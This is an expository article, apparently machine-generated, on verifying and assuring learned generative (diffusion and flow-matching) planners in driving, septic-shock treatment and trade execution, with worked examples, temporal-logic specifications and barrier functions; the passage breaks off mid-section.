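# Assurance and verification of learned generative planners in autonomous systems, healthcare and finance

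## How generative planners work and what assurance means

A generative planner is a neural network that learns patterns in recorded trajectories and plans by generating new trajectories. A trajectory may be a car's path over the next few seconds, a course of treatment over a day or a sequence of trades over an afternoon. The method comes from image generators and uses the same mathematics to turn random noise into a trajectory instead of a picture. Since 2022, researchers have applied it to robots, cars, intensive care and financial markets, where a bad plan can do serious harm.

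Assurance means giving good grounds for trusting a generative planner in a particular job. An engineer can read a conventional planner's rules and objective, but a generative planner has only weights fitted to past behaviour. Each plan is a random draw, so two runs from the same situation can give different plans. The sampling method determines what anyone can show about those draws in advance.

### A plan as a table of numbers

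The older way to plan with machine learning combines a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, with a separate optimiser, which searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) observed in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that this combination rarely works as described, because a strong optimiser produces plans that exploit the model's errors. Their planner, Diffuser, merges the two steps, so that sampling from the model is nearly the same as planning.

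What Diffuser samples is a table with one column per time step. The upper part of each column holds the state $s_t$ (where things stand) and the lower part the action $a_t$ (what to do next):

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

Here is one small plan of this form for each sector, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Row | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
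|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car passing a crate (1-second steps) | State: distance along lane (m) | 0 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| | State: offset left of lane centre (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Action: speed (m/s) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | – |
| | Action: sideways shift (m) | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | – |
| Patient in septic shock (4-hour steps) | State: mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 58 | 62 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
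| | State: lactate (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| | Action: intravenous fluid (ml) | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 0 | – |
| | Action: vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – |
| Sale of 10,000 shares (15-minute steps) | State: shares left | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| | State: price | 50.00 | 49.95 | 49.92 | 49.91 | 49.91 |
| | Action: shares to sell | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – |

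The car swings out around a crate on the right of the lane, about 17 metres ahead, and back again. The patient has a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) raise the pressure, and lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, falls. By the end, the plan meets the recovery targets that *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) uses for such patients, a pressure of at least 65 and a lactate of at most 2. The share sale is an example of optimal execution, which means trading a large block over a period on the best terms available. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to market changes in the meantime.

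In all three plans, the action rows are instructions and most of the state rows are forecasts, which vary widely in quality. A car's position can be calculated almost entirely from its speed and steering. A patient's blood pressure can't be calculated that way from the doses, and the share price depends on other traders, who may react to the sale. The executed trajectory (what the car, patient or portfolio actually goes through) can therefore diverge quickly from the plan, and it does so sooner in medicine and finance than on the road.

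### From noise to a plan

Diffuser uses two kinds of time. Planning time, the subscript $t$, indexes the columns of the table and corresponds to time in the world. Denoising time, the superscript $i$, counts the rounds of refinement that turn noise into a plan, all of which the computer completes before the first action.

To train the network, one takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, picks a random $i$ between 1 and $N$, and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to every entry:

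$$\tau^i = k_i\,\tau^0 + \sigma_i\,\epsilon$$

The weight $k_i$ shrinks and $\sigma_i$ grows with $i$, so $\tau^1$ is close to the recording and $\tau^N$ is close to pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy table together with $i$ and has to predict the noise. Training lowers the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\epsilon,\tau^0}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\rVert^2\right]$$

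To plan, the program runs the process backwards. It fills a table with random numbers, $\tau^N$. In each round, it uses the predicted noise to compute a mean $\mu$ for a slightly cleaner table, then draws that table from a Gaussian around the mean, $\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma^i)$. After $N$ rounds, $\tau^0$ is the plan. The program refines all columns at once. The network compares only neighbouring columns in each round, but over many rounds these local adjustments spread along the table until the whole plan is consistent. Janner and colleagues trained a model only on straight-line paths and found that it could join two of them into a V. This ability is useful in a planner, but it makes assessment harder because an assessor cannot tell which plans the model will make by inspecting the recorded data.

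Without a constraint, the sampler would return any plausible trajectory, starting anywhere. The program therefore overwrites the first state in the table with the observed current state after every round, and the network fills in the rest to match. Image editors use the same method, called inpainting, to complete a picture around a fixed patch. The program can also set a destination this way, by writing it into the last column.

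A plausible plan need not be a good one, and this is where guidance comes in. Janner and colleagues train another network, $\mathcal{J}$, to predict the total reward of a trajectory. At each round the program computes the gradient of $\mathcal{J}$, which is the direction of change that raises the predicted reward fastest, and shifts the mean that way before drawing:

$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma^i\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu),\ \Sigma^i\right)$$

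The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly guidance shifts the mean. In theory, the guided sampler draws from $\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, where $p$ is the learned distribution of trajectories and $h$ is large for desirable ones. Exact sampling from this distribution is intractable, so the sampler uses the shifted mean as an approximation, which works when $h$ is smooth. Even exact sampling would make bad plans rarer without ruling them out, unless $h$ were zero on all of them. $\mathcal{J}$ is also a learned network and has its own errors.

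The system then carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again from fresh noise. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Planner, controller and world form a closed loop in which the system follows each plan for only one step, so a guarantee about a single plan covers little of what the car will do over a minute. Replanning from scratch at every step is also slow. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again. On a simulated walking task, they could cut the number of denoising rounds to a tenth with only a small loss in performance.

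This procedure does not include the law of motion $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. A classical planner imposes that law as a constraint, whereas Diffuser learns it as a regularity in the recordings, so its plans can violate it, as they can violate traffic rules or dose limits. Checking the physics separately is not enough either. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as a plain dynamics model inside a conventional optimiser, the result was no better than random.

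In the 2022 results, Diffuser averaged 119.5 in simulated mazes, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert. The best earlier learning method in the comparison averaged 47.0. On simulated block stacking, Diffuser averaged 54.4 out of 100, well above the 8.1 of the better of two rivals but still far from dependable.

### Other ways to generate a plan

*Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of diffusion in learned decision-making into six roles, from planning trajectories to modelling rewards. Three methods related to Diffuser matter most here, and their differences affect what an assessor can check.

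Flow matching replaces the many noisy rounds of diffusion with a smooth path from noise to data. Training draws noise $z$ and a recorded example $x$, and picks a point on the straight line between them, $x_u = (1-u)\,z + u\,x$, with $u$ between 0 and 1. The network learns the velocity that carries the point along the line, $x - z$, by minimizing $\lVert v_\theta(x_u, c, u) - (x - z)\rVert^2$, where $c$ is the current situation. To plan, the program starts from noise and follows the learned velocities. *FlowLOB* (2026) presents this method alongside diffusion for generating market data, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it for an NVIDIA driving model that turns noise into accelerations and curvatures. The main attraction is speed. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that an earlier version of that model generated a trajectory in five steps and 8.75 milliseconds, compared with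 222 milliseconds when generating it piece by piece. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) sees a further advantage in the fact that fixing the starting noise makes the path deterministic, so an investigator can replay how a plan arose. This helps after an accident, though a replayable plan can still be dangerous. Diffusion can offer the same advantage, since *FlowLOB* also uses a deterministic equation to sample from its diffusion model.

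Return-conditioned sequence models choose actions to match a desired reward instead of turning noise into a plan. The best known, the Decision Transformer of 2021, is built like a language model. It takes a running record of states, actions and the reward still to come, and outputs the next action. To get good behaviour, a user sets the reward still to come to a high value and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Because the model produces actions one at a time, it is a generative planner only in a loose sense. Setting a high value does not guarantee that the model will achieve it, and if the value exceeds any in the training data, the model has to extrapolate. In a comparison by Janner and colleagues on simulated locomotion, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and Diffuser 77.5, a small difference.

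Action-chunk policies, such as Diffusion Policy, the standard example in robotics, use the same denoising method but generate only the lower half of the table, a short run of actions given the current state: $p_\theta(a_{t:t+H-1} \mid s_t)$. An assessor can read the car's predicted position at the crate from the full table above. An action chunk contains no forecast, only the speeds and shifts, so the assessor needs a separate model of the car to find out where they lead.

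### Guiding the sampler, or sampling and choosing

Planners after Diffuser changed its design in many ways, mostly without controlled comparisons. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models to find which design choices matter. They searched for the best configuration and then changed one component at a time. The main tasks were simulated and included finding a way through a maze, walking a many-legged robot through a maze, and handling objects in a kitchen with a robot arm.

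Most surprisingly, Lu and colleagues found that planning without guidance worked best overall. In this method, the planner draws a batch of plans from the learned distribution and a separate network, the critic, picks the one with the highest predicted value. They compared it with Diffuser's gradient method and with a version that takes the desired return as an input. The unguided method fell slightly behind only in the kitchen environment, where the version with the desired return as input did better. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the maze recordings contain many near-optimal runs, so a good plan is likely to turn up in the batch, while most of the kitchen recordings are mediocre and the sampler needs guidance. If that is right, the finding should carry over to sectors with plenty of expert records and fail where good examples are scarce.

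The planner they assembled from their best choices scored 83.2 in the robot mazes, against 13.3 for Diffuser. Several changes besides the sampling contributed to that gap, including planning in jumps, with each column of the plan several steps after the last, and generating only states, with a separate network working out the actions. Both changes improve performance but complicate verification. A plan in jumps omits the states in between, and there are now three networks to examine: the planner, the critic and the one that supplies the actions. Planning beat diffusion policies in the mazes and the kitchen but lost to them on locomotion tasks where the aim is just to run fast.

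Sampling several plans and then choosing one can help with safety because the candidates are complete before the system acts, so unacceptable ones can be discarded. But the more plans the critic ranks, the more likely it is to choose one whose value it overrates. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory with a different Lu as first author, points out that top-scoring plans may begin with moves that no action could produce. Its method discards the least consistent candidates before the critic chooses. The 2025 comparison measured only total reward, so it does not show how often such plans lead to harm, and it lists safety among the topics for later work.

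### From research to use

Driving is well ahead of the other two sectors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driverless taxis in which a generative model produces trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) reports that the cars had driven over 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives 200 million by August 2026. Those miles are evidence about the whole system, including the checking layer, and not about the generative model alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to steering in one network, do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since rivals such as Tesla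 and Wayve are betting on the end-to-end approach. The checking layer has not removed every fault. Dai and colleagues describe a December 2025 recall over software that could let Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses.

In China, Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports mass production of its MACH VLA model, which combines perception, prediction and planning for assisted driving. A trade-press article, *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA*, describes a Li Auto architecture that uses a diffusion model to refine the driving trajectory. Some cars on sale therefore probably use diffusion sampling, though the two documents do not quite establish this.

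Most published driving planners are far from that stage. According to *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026), the best-known diffusion planners had been tested only on replayed data or in simple simulators, never with production driving software under real-time limits. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) likewise places most academic systems among prototypes and controlled tests. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a road test in which a compressed planner on an experimental car produced a trajectory in about 93 milliseconds, in two urban scenarios. The test shows that the planner can run on a car's computer, but two scenarios are too few to show much about safety. Speed doesn't indicate safety either. *DriveSafer* (2026)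 starts from a planner that runs at 45 frames per second and still fails catastrophically in many benchmark scenes.

The medical research uses records of past patients. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a diffusion-based method on the records of 5,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis and evaluated it in simulations that began from other patients' starting states. No patient received a dose on its advice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the same hospital database.

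There is even less published evidence in finance. *FlowOE* (2025) uses flow matching to imitate expert strategies for selling large blocks, with a mathematical model in place of a real market. *FlowLOB* generates artificial order books (the lists of standing offers to buy and sell) and does not trade. Trading firms have good reason to keep their methods secret, so they may be using generative planners that do not appear in the literature and that outsiders cannot assess.

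### Verification, validation and assurance

Suppose a hospital is considering software that proposes treatment plans like the one in the table. The hospital writes a specification, a precise statement it can check against a trajectory. This one requires that mean arterial pressure reach 65 mmHg within eight hours and stay there, and that the vasopressor dose never exceed 0.5 µg/kg/min.

Verification establishes whether the system meets the specification. For the single plan in the table this takes a few comparisons, and the plan passes. For the planner it is a much larger claim, about every plan the sampler might draw from every starting state the hospital has in mind. It is larger again if "pressure" means the patient's real pressure and not the forecast in the table. (Usage varies between companies. What Waymo calls its onboard validation layer does verification in this sense.)

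Validation establishes whether the specification is right for its real use. This one is not, because it sets no limit on fluids. A planner could satisfy it every time by giving a patient with a weak heart so much fluid that their lungs filled with it. Verification would not reveal the mistake, because the planner is doing exactly what the specification requires. Finding it requires clinicians who know such patients, and evidence about what happened to them.

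Assurance is justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a planner might propose doses for adults with septic shock in one intensive-care unit, with a doctor approving each dose. Confidence then depends on the verification results, the validation of the specification, and facts outside the planner, such as whether tired doctors notice a bad proposal. If the hospital later connects the software directly to the infusion pumps, the verification results remain valid, but the earlier confidence is no longer justified because it depended partly on the doctor's review.

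Dai and colleagues define assurance differently, as a property of the closed loop in deployment. The system must keep its actions feasible and withstand distribution shift (a difference between the situations in the data and those met in use), and people must be able to detect its failures, recover from them and audit what happened. This is a useful checklist, but a planner could have all of these properties without anyone being able to show it, and a hospital or regulator has to decide based on what can be shown. Dai and colleagues also hold that the quality of a model is not by itself evidence of safe operation. By that standard, a high score in simulated continuations of old patient records justifies studying a treatment planner further, but not yet using it to treat patients.

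## What exactly has to be verified

A few comparisons showed that the hospital's treatment plan met its specification, but not that the software was safe. A safety claim can be about any of four objects, and people often cite evidence about one as if it applied to another. In the table, $\tau$ is a plan, $\xi$ is an executed trajectory and $\varphi$ is a specification, and $\tau \models \varphi$ means that $\tau$ satisfies $\varphi$.

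| Object | Claim | For the car and the crate |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | $\tau \models \varphi$ | This path clears the crate |
| Distribution of plans | $\Pr(\tau \models \varphi) \ge 1-\delta$ in every situation of a stated kind | Hardly any path the sampler could draw hits a crate |
| Executed trajectory | $\xi \models \varphi$ | The car got past the crate |
| Closed loop over a deployment | $\Pr(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_M \models \varphi) \ge 1-\varepsilon$ | The fleet will probably hit nothing all year |

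One good plan is weak evidence about the distribution it was drawn from, because the next draw may be different. Even with a low error rate, a planner can produce bad plans often. If one plan in 10,000 is bad and a car replans ten times a second, it draws 36,000 plans an hour, and three or four will be bad. Most will do no harm, because the car follows each for only a tenth of a second. The number that do harm depends on the car and the road, which the distribution of plans doesn't describe.

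The car also may not act on the best plan it has. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a driving planner that generates several candidate plans and then selects one. When they improved the generator without changing the selector, the average score of the best candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while that of the selected candidate fell slightly, from 89.82 to 89.64. The gap between the two more than tripled.

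### Safe waypoints, unsafe path

The waypoints in the car's plan are one second apart, and the car covers about 7 metres between two of them. A worse plan would drive straight on, with waypoints at 15 and 22 metres. If we treat the car as a point and the crate extends across the lane centre from 17 to 18 metres, these waypoints are 2 and 4 metres from the crate. A check that requires one metre of clearance at every waypoint would therefore pass this plan, even though it goes through the crate.

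Checking more points helps, but some path always remains between them. What closes the gap is a limit on how fast things can change. Let $g(t)$ be the shortfall in clearance, here $1 - d(t)$, where $d$ is the distance to the crate and counts as negative inside it. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ per second, then between two checks $\Delta$ seconds apart

$$g(t) \le \frac{g_i + g_{i+1} + L\Delta}{2}$$

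In the worst case, the shortfall rises as fast as it can after one check, then falls as fast as it can until the next. The right-hand side is the shortfall at the peak, where those two lines meet. For the car, $g_i = -1$, $g_{i+1} = -3$, $L = 7$ and $\Delta = 1$, which gives 1.5. The plan fails because this value is positive, and that is the correct result because the car is half a metre inside the crate at the crate's middle. With checks every tenth of a second, a clearance of 1.35 metres at the checked points guarantees one metre between them.

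Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* and measure how much it matters for simulated robots that push, stack and assemble objects. Their method simulates a short run of actions in advance and checks whether the remaining task error stays under a limit curve, which allows temporary setbacks but requires net progress by the end. They count how many executed runs passed this check at the simulator's time steps, and how many also met the bound between steps. For each task, the table shows the limit curve with the largest gap between these two counts. It also includes a flat curve for stacking.

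| Task | Limit curve | Passed at checked points | Also passed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Fitted to demonstrations | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| Stacking three cubes | Fitted to demonstrations | 81.6% | 54.2% |
| Stacking three cubes | Flat, with ample room | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Threading two nuts onto pegs | Fitted to demonstrations | 97.1% | 44.1% |

The gap seems to arise when a motion runs close to its limit, such as when a car squeezes past a crate. It disappeared when the curve lay far above the error during the motion, so only the end point decided the result. Coarse sampling does not explain the gap, because the simulator's steps were 10 milliseconds apart in the pushing task and 2 milliseconds apart in the others.

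These figures concern progress on a task, not collisions. The gap measures how much of the apparent success depends on points that nobody checked. It does not mean that 53 in every 100 nut-threading runs hid a violation, because a run that fails the bound may still have stayed under the curve. Passing the bound is not proof either, because Paiola and colleagues estimated $L$ from the same samples.

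Another way to avoid the problem is to generate a curve instead of waypoints. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a four-legged robot that produces eight control points of a B-spline, a smooth curve that stays inside the convex hull of its control points (in two dimensions, the shape a rubber band would make around them). If the hull misses the crate, so does the whole curve. But the hull may touch a crate that the curve avoids, so checking the hull rejects some good plans.

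### A safe plan that the car cannot follow

Now suppose the crate falls off a lorry 4 metres in front of the car, which is travelling at 8 metres per second. The planner returns a smooth path that passes 1.5 metres to the left, clear of the crate at every point. The car has half a second to move 1.5 metres sideways. From $d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, it needs a sideways acceleration of 12 m/s², but ordinary tyres on a dry road allow perhaps 8 or 9. The car slides wide of its path and hits the crate. The planner does not enforce the law of motion, so it can return a path that the car cannot follow.

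Engineers usually deal with smaller deviations by adding a margin. If the controller always keeps the car within $e$ metres of the plan, a plan with a clearance of $1 + e$ metres gives an executed path with a clearance of at least 1 metre. But this bound holds only for plans the car can drive. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes staying close to the planned goals a separate condition. The robots must also keep apart and complete their tasks along the paths they actually take.

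In medicine and finance, there is usually no such $e$. A nurse can give the planned doses while the patient's blood pressure departs from its predicted course, and a broker can place every planned sell order without finding a buyer.

### Left, right, left

Suppose the crate is in the middle of the lane, 16 metres ahead, so that passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good. Both options appear in the recordings and in the learned distribution. The car replans ten times a second, and the draws happen to alternate between left and right, so its sideways movements cancel out. After a second and a half it is still in the middle of the lane, 4 metres from the crate. The next plan also clears the crate by 1.5 metres, but it needs the same impossible 12 m/s², and the car hits the crate. Every plan cleared the crate, and the car would have avoided it by sticking to any of the early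 ones.

Alternation causes the crash only if something else also fails, in this case the tyres. If the car carried out the first piece of every plan exactly, and each of those pieces was clear of the crate, its whole path would be clear. Slow steering could have the same effect as the tyres, as could a controller that averages successive plans, since the average of left and right is straight ahead. A proof about plans can therefore extend to the executed path only if it includes the car's dynamics and shows that the car will always have a safe plan it can follow.

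Real planners do sometimes switch sides of an obstacle between successive plans. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports a simulated obstacle-avoidance task in which 3.97% of successive plans changed route around the same obstacle when the sampler used independent noise each time. Aligning the noise with the plan under way cut this to 3.17%, and success rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. The robot still used several routes, so the gain did not come from restricting it to one. But switching fell by much less than success rose, and smoother transitions between plans may explain part of the gain. SanD-Planner addresses the same problem by giving the network the previous plan's heading as an input.

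A plan that is executed correctly can still be unsafe in deployment. Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*, plan four footsteps at a time for a simulated humanoid, and point out that a step can be harmless now but make a later fall inevitable, which checking those four footsteps alone would not reveal. In the moving-obstacle tests in *RA-DP* (2025), a guided diffusion policy that replanned slowly often collided before it received the obstacle's new position. Other people also react to what the system does. Pei and colleagues ran a standard planner, Diffusion Planner, on one set of driving scenes, where it averaged 89.87 when the other road users replayed their recorded movements and 82.38 when they responded to the car.

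### Writing the requirement down

All four claims depend on $\varphi$, which somebody has to write. The usual language for requirements on numbers that change over time is signal temporal logic (STL). *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines a version for trajectories with discrete steps. A basic statement has the form $\mu(s_k) \ge 0$, where $\mu$ turns the state at step $k$ into a number, such as the pressure minus 65. "Not" and "and" combine such statements, and three operators add time:

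- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("until") holds at step $k$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some step from $k+a$ to $k+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step from $k$ until then. For example, the car stays below 3 metres per second until it is past the crate.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at least once in the window.
- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds throughout the window.

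Besides being true or false of a trajectory, a formula has a robustness score. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as a measure of how far the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. The score of a basic statement is $\mu(s_k)$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "always" takes the smallest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. Because a program can compute gradients of a smoothed score, Eappen and colleagues use it to guide a diffusion sampler.

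The patient's plan has five steps, four hours apart, so it is short enough to work through by hand. The hospital wanted the pressure to reach 65 within eight hours and stay there. A natural translation is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(P \ge 65)$, which means that at some step within eight hours, the pressure is at least 65 and remains so for the next two steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
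|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure $P$ (mmHg) | 58 | 62 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| $P - 65$ | −7 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Smallest value over this step and the next two | −7 | −3 | 1 | – | – |

"Eventually" takes the largest number in the bottom row, so the score is 1. The plan passes by 1 mmHg.

The translation is wrong, though. Pressures of 66, 66, 66, 50 and 50 also score 1, even though the patient goes back into shock, because the first three steps satisfy the inner formula and the last two no longer count. The correct formula is simpler, $\mathbf{G}_{[2,4]}(P \ge 65)$. It gives the original plan a score of 1 and the relapsing patient's pressures a score of −15.

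Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to spot. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether given STL constraints would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to accept invalid specifications. The game is very different from a hospital, where clinicians would at least know the subject, but erring towards approval is the more dangerous kind of error. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of a related logic, notes that a tool applies a misunderstood formula exactly as written, with no safeguard. The requirements in a long list can also contradict one another, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls checking them efficiently for consistency an important open problem.

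The robustness score also depends on how each constraint is scaled. Suppose the specification also includes the dose limit $\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(v \le 0.5)$, where $v$ is the vasopressor dose in µg/kg/min. The highest planned dose is 0.15, so this part scores 0.35. Joining constraints with "and" takes the lowest score, so the whole specification scores 0.35 and the dose appears to be the tighter constraint. But this compares µg/kg/min with mmHg. If a clinician decides that 5 mmHg matters as much as 0.1 µg/kg/min, the scores become 0.2 for pressure and 3.5 for dose, and pressure is the tighter constraint. The plan that maximizes robustness can therefore depend on these scales, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

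Here is one specification for each sector, with illustrative limits.

| Sector | Specification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,H]}(d \ge 1)$ | Stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle |
| Septic shock | $\mathbf{G}_{[2,4]}(P \ge 65) \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(v \le 0.5)$ | Pressure of at least 65 mmHg from hour 8 to hour 16, vasopressor dose never above 0.5 µg/kg/min |
| Trading | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,H]}(x \le 10) \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,H]}(\ell \le 0.2)$ | Exposure of at most 10 million dollars, loss since the opening of at most 0.2 million |

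A car can satisfy the one-metre driving rule by staying parked. The rule also ignores speed, although a gap that is ample at walking pace is dangerously small on a motorway. It requires the same distance from a plastic bag as from a child, and it covers only obstacles that the sensors have detected.

The medical rule still lacks a fluid limit. Also, 65 mmHg may be too low for someone with long-standing high blood pressure. As with the waypoint problem, the rule doesn't cover what happens between readings, which are four hours apart.

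The trading rule values positions at quoted prices, which can vanish when everyone sells at once, and it does not account for whether the positions would all fall together. A planner could also respect both limits while manipulating the market. No planner can guarantee the loss limit, because a share price can fall sharply overnight while the portfolio still holds the shares.

### Why generative planners resist verification

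The case for thinking that generative planners are unusually hard to verify has six premises, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Network size is the most familiar obstacle to verification. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools handle only simple networks of shallow or moderate depth, and often cannot analyze transformers and diffusion models. This problem applies to any large learned controller. Diffusion makes it worse because it runs the network many times before the first action, and the verifier's approximation errors can build up with each run. A smaller network or fewer runs would help, but would probably reduce performance somewhat.

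Random sampling is the easiest part of the problem to remove, because fixing the random seed fixes all the noise that the sampler uses. The planner is then a deterministic function, though still a very large one, and the verifier has to check it in every situation the planner may meet. Even with a fixed seed, a small change in the observation can switch the output from a left-hand plan to a right-hand one. If the seed gives a bad plan in some situation, it will do so every time that situation recurs.

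Even with the seed fixed, many situations have several valid plans, so a tester can't compare the output with a single correct plan, and a verifier can't simply average the valid ones. Many verification methods enclose all possible outputs in a simple shape such as a box, and Manganaris and colleagues report that boxes fit scattered sets of outputs badly. The smallest box around the plans that pass the crate on the left and on the right also contains the crate, so the verifier has to report a possible collision even if no plan comes near it. Other learned controllers face the same choice of sides, and one that outputs a single average path may do worse by steering at the crate. Designers can reduce the problem by using a simple rule to pick a side and keep to it, and a sampler to fill in the path, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made a generative planner attractive.

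Guidance pushes samples away from the recorded data, into regions where there is less evidence about how the planner behaves. Paiola and colleagues measured a similar effect in the block-pushing task, where they searched for good seeds instead of using gradients. With an unrestricted search, 34.1% of the executed stretches of motion were unlike the demonstrations, compared with 11.3% when they kept the seeds within the usual range and 9.6% for held-out demonstrations. The unrestricted search also succeeded more often (96.0% against 86.5%), so unfamiliar motion is not necessarily bad. But they tested each plan in the same simulator that later executed it, which is not possible in a hospital or on a road. Drawing a batch of plans and choosing the best one mostly avoids the drift. With 200 draws, 4.9% of the motion was unfamiliar and 82.5% of attempts succeeded.

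Incomplete specifications affect every controller, learned or not, and no design removes the problem. Learned planners pick up some unwritten rules from their data, but only approximately. In a toy example, Ioannidis and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on numbers between −1 and 1, and some of its samples still fell outside that range. A planner trained only on safe driving can therefore produce an unsafe plan, and no check will catch it if the rule it breaks was never written down.

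Distribution shift affects every system that learns from data. In the tests by Pei and colleagues, Diffusion Planner scored 89.87 on ordinary scenes and 24.71 on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions. *RAPiD* (2026) shows the kind of failure that leads to such a low score: in one InterPlan scene the same planner hits a pedestrian, and in another it passes an obstacle and stays in the oncoming lane. The two other generative planners that Pei and colleagues tested also scored below 40 on InterPlan. They give no InterPlan score for a conventional planner, so these results can't show that generative planners are more affected by the shift than conventional ones. An operator can limit the shift by restricting where and when the system runs, but can't eliminate it.

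The six premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from them. Size, incomplete specifications and distribution shift make all large learned controllers hard to verify. Generative planners add three difficulties: they run the network repeatedly, their valid plans lie in scattered sets, and guidance steers their output. A designer can reduce each of these, but only by accepting a trade-off. None of the six premises makes it hard to check a single finished plan against a written specification, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

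## Enforcing constraints while a plan is being sampled

Checking a finished plan is easy, but rejecting it leaves the car without one, so it would be better if the sampler produced plans that satisfy the specification in the first place. Guidance makes bad plans rarer but can't rule them out. In each round, guidance pushes the plan one way while the network pulls it back toward familiar trajectories, and the sampler then draws at random around the result. No guidance strength suits every situation, because a weak push sometimes fails to clear the crate and a strong one distorts the plan.

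In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added obstacles to a simulated maze and sampled 100 plans with each method. They scored each plan's position on a scale where 0 is the edge of an obstacle and −1 is its centre. The worst plan from the plain Diffuser scored −0.983, almost at the centre of an obstacle. Guidance improved the worst score only to −0.789 and cut the average task score from 1.598 to 0.384. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) found that the benefit of another form of guidance varied by task. It raised the share of safe runs from 6% to 88% for a simulated robot arm, but only from 0% to 4% in one maze and not at all in a harder one.

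To get a guarantee, researchers have replaced the push with a hard condition from control theory.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function gives each state a number $b$ that is non-negative exactly when the state is safe. Suppose the crate blocks the whole lane 17 metres ahead, and the car must stay at least a metre short of it. If the car has covered $x$ metres, then $b = 16 - x$ is the room it has left. Forbidding negative values of $b$ is not enough, because a fast car may reach zero with no time to brake. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast $b$ may fall:

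$$\dot b \ge -\kappa\, b$$

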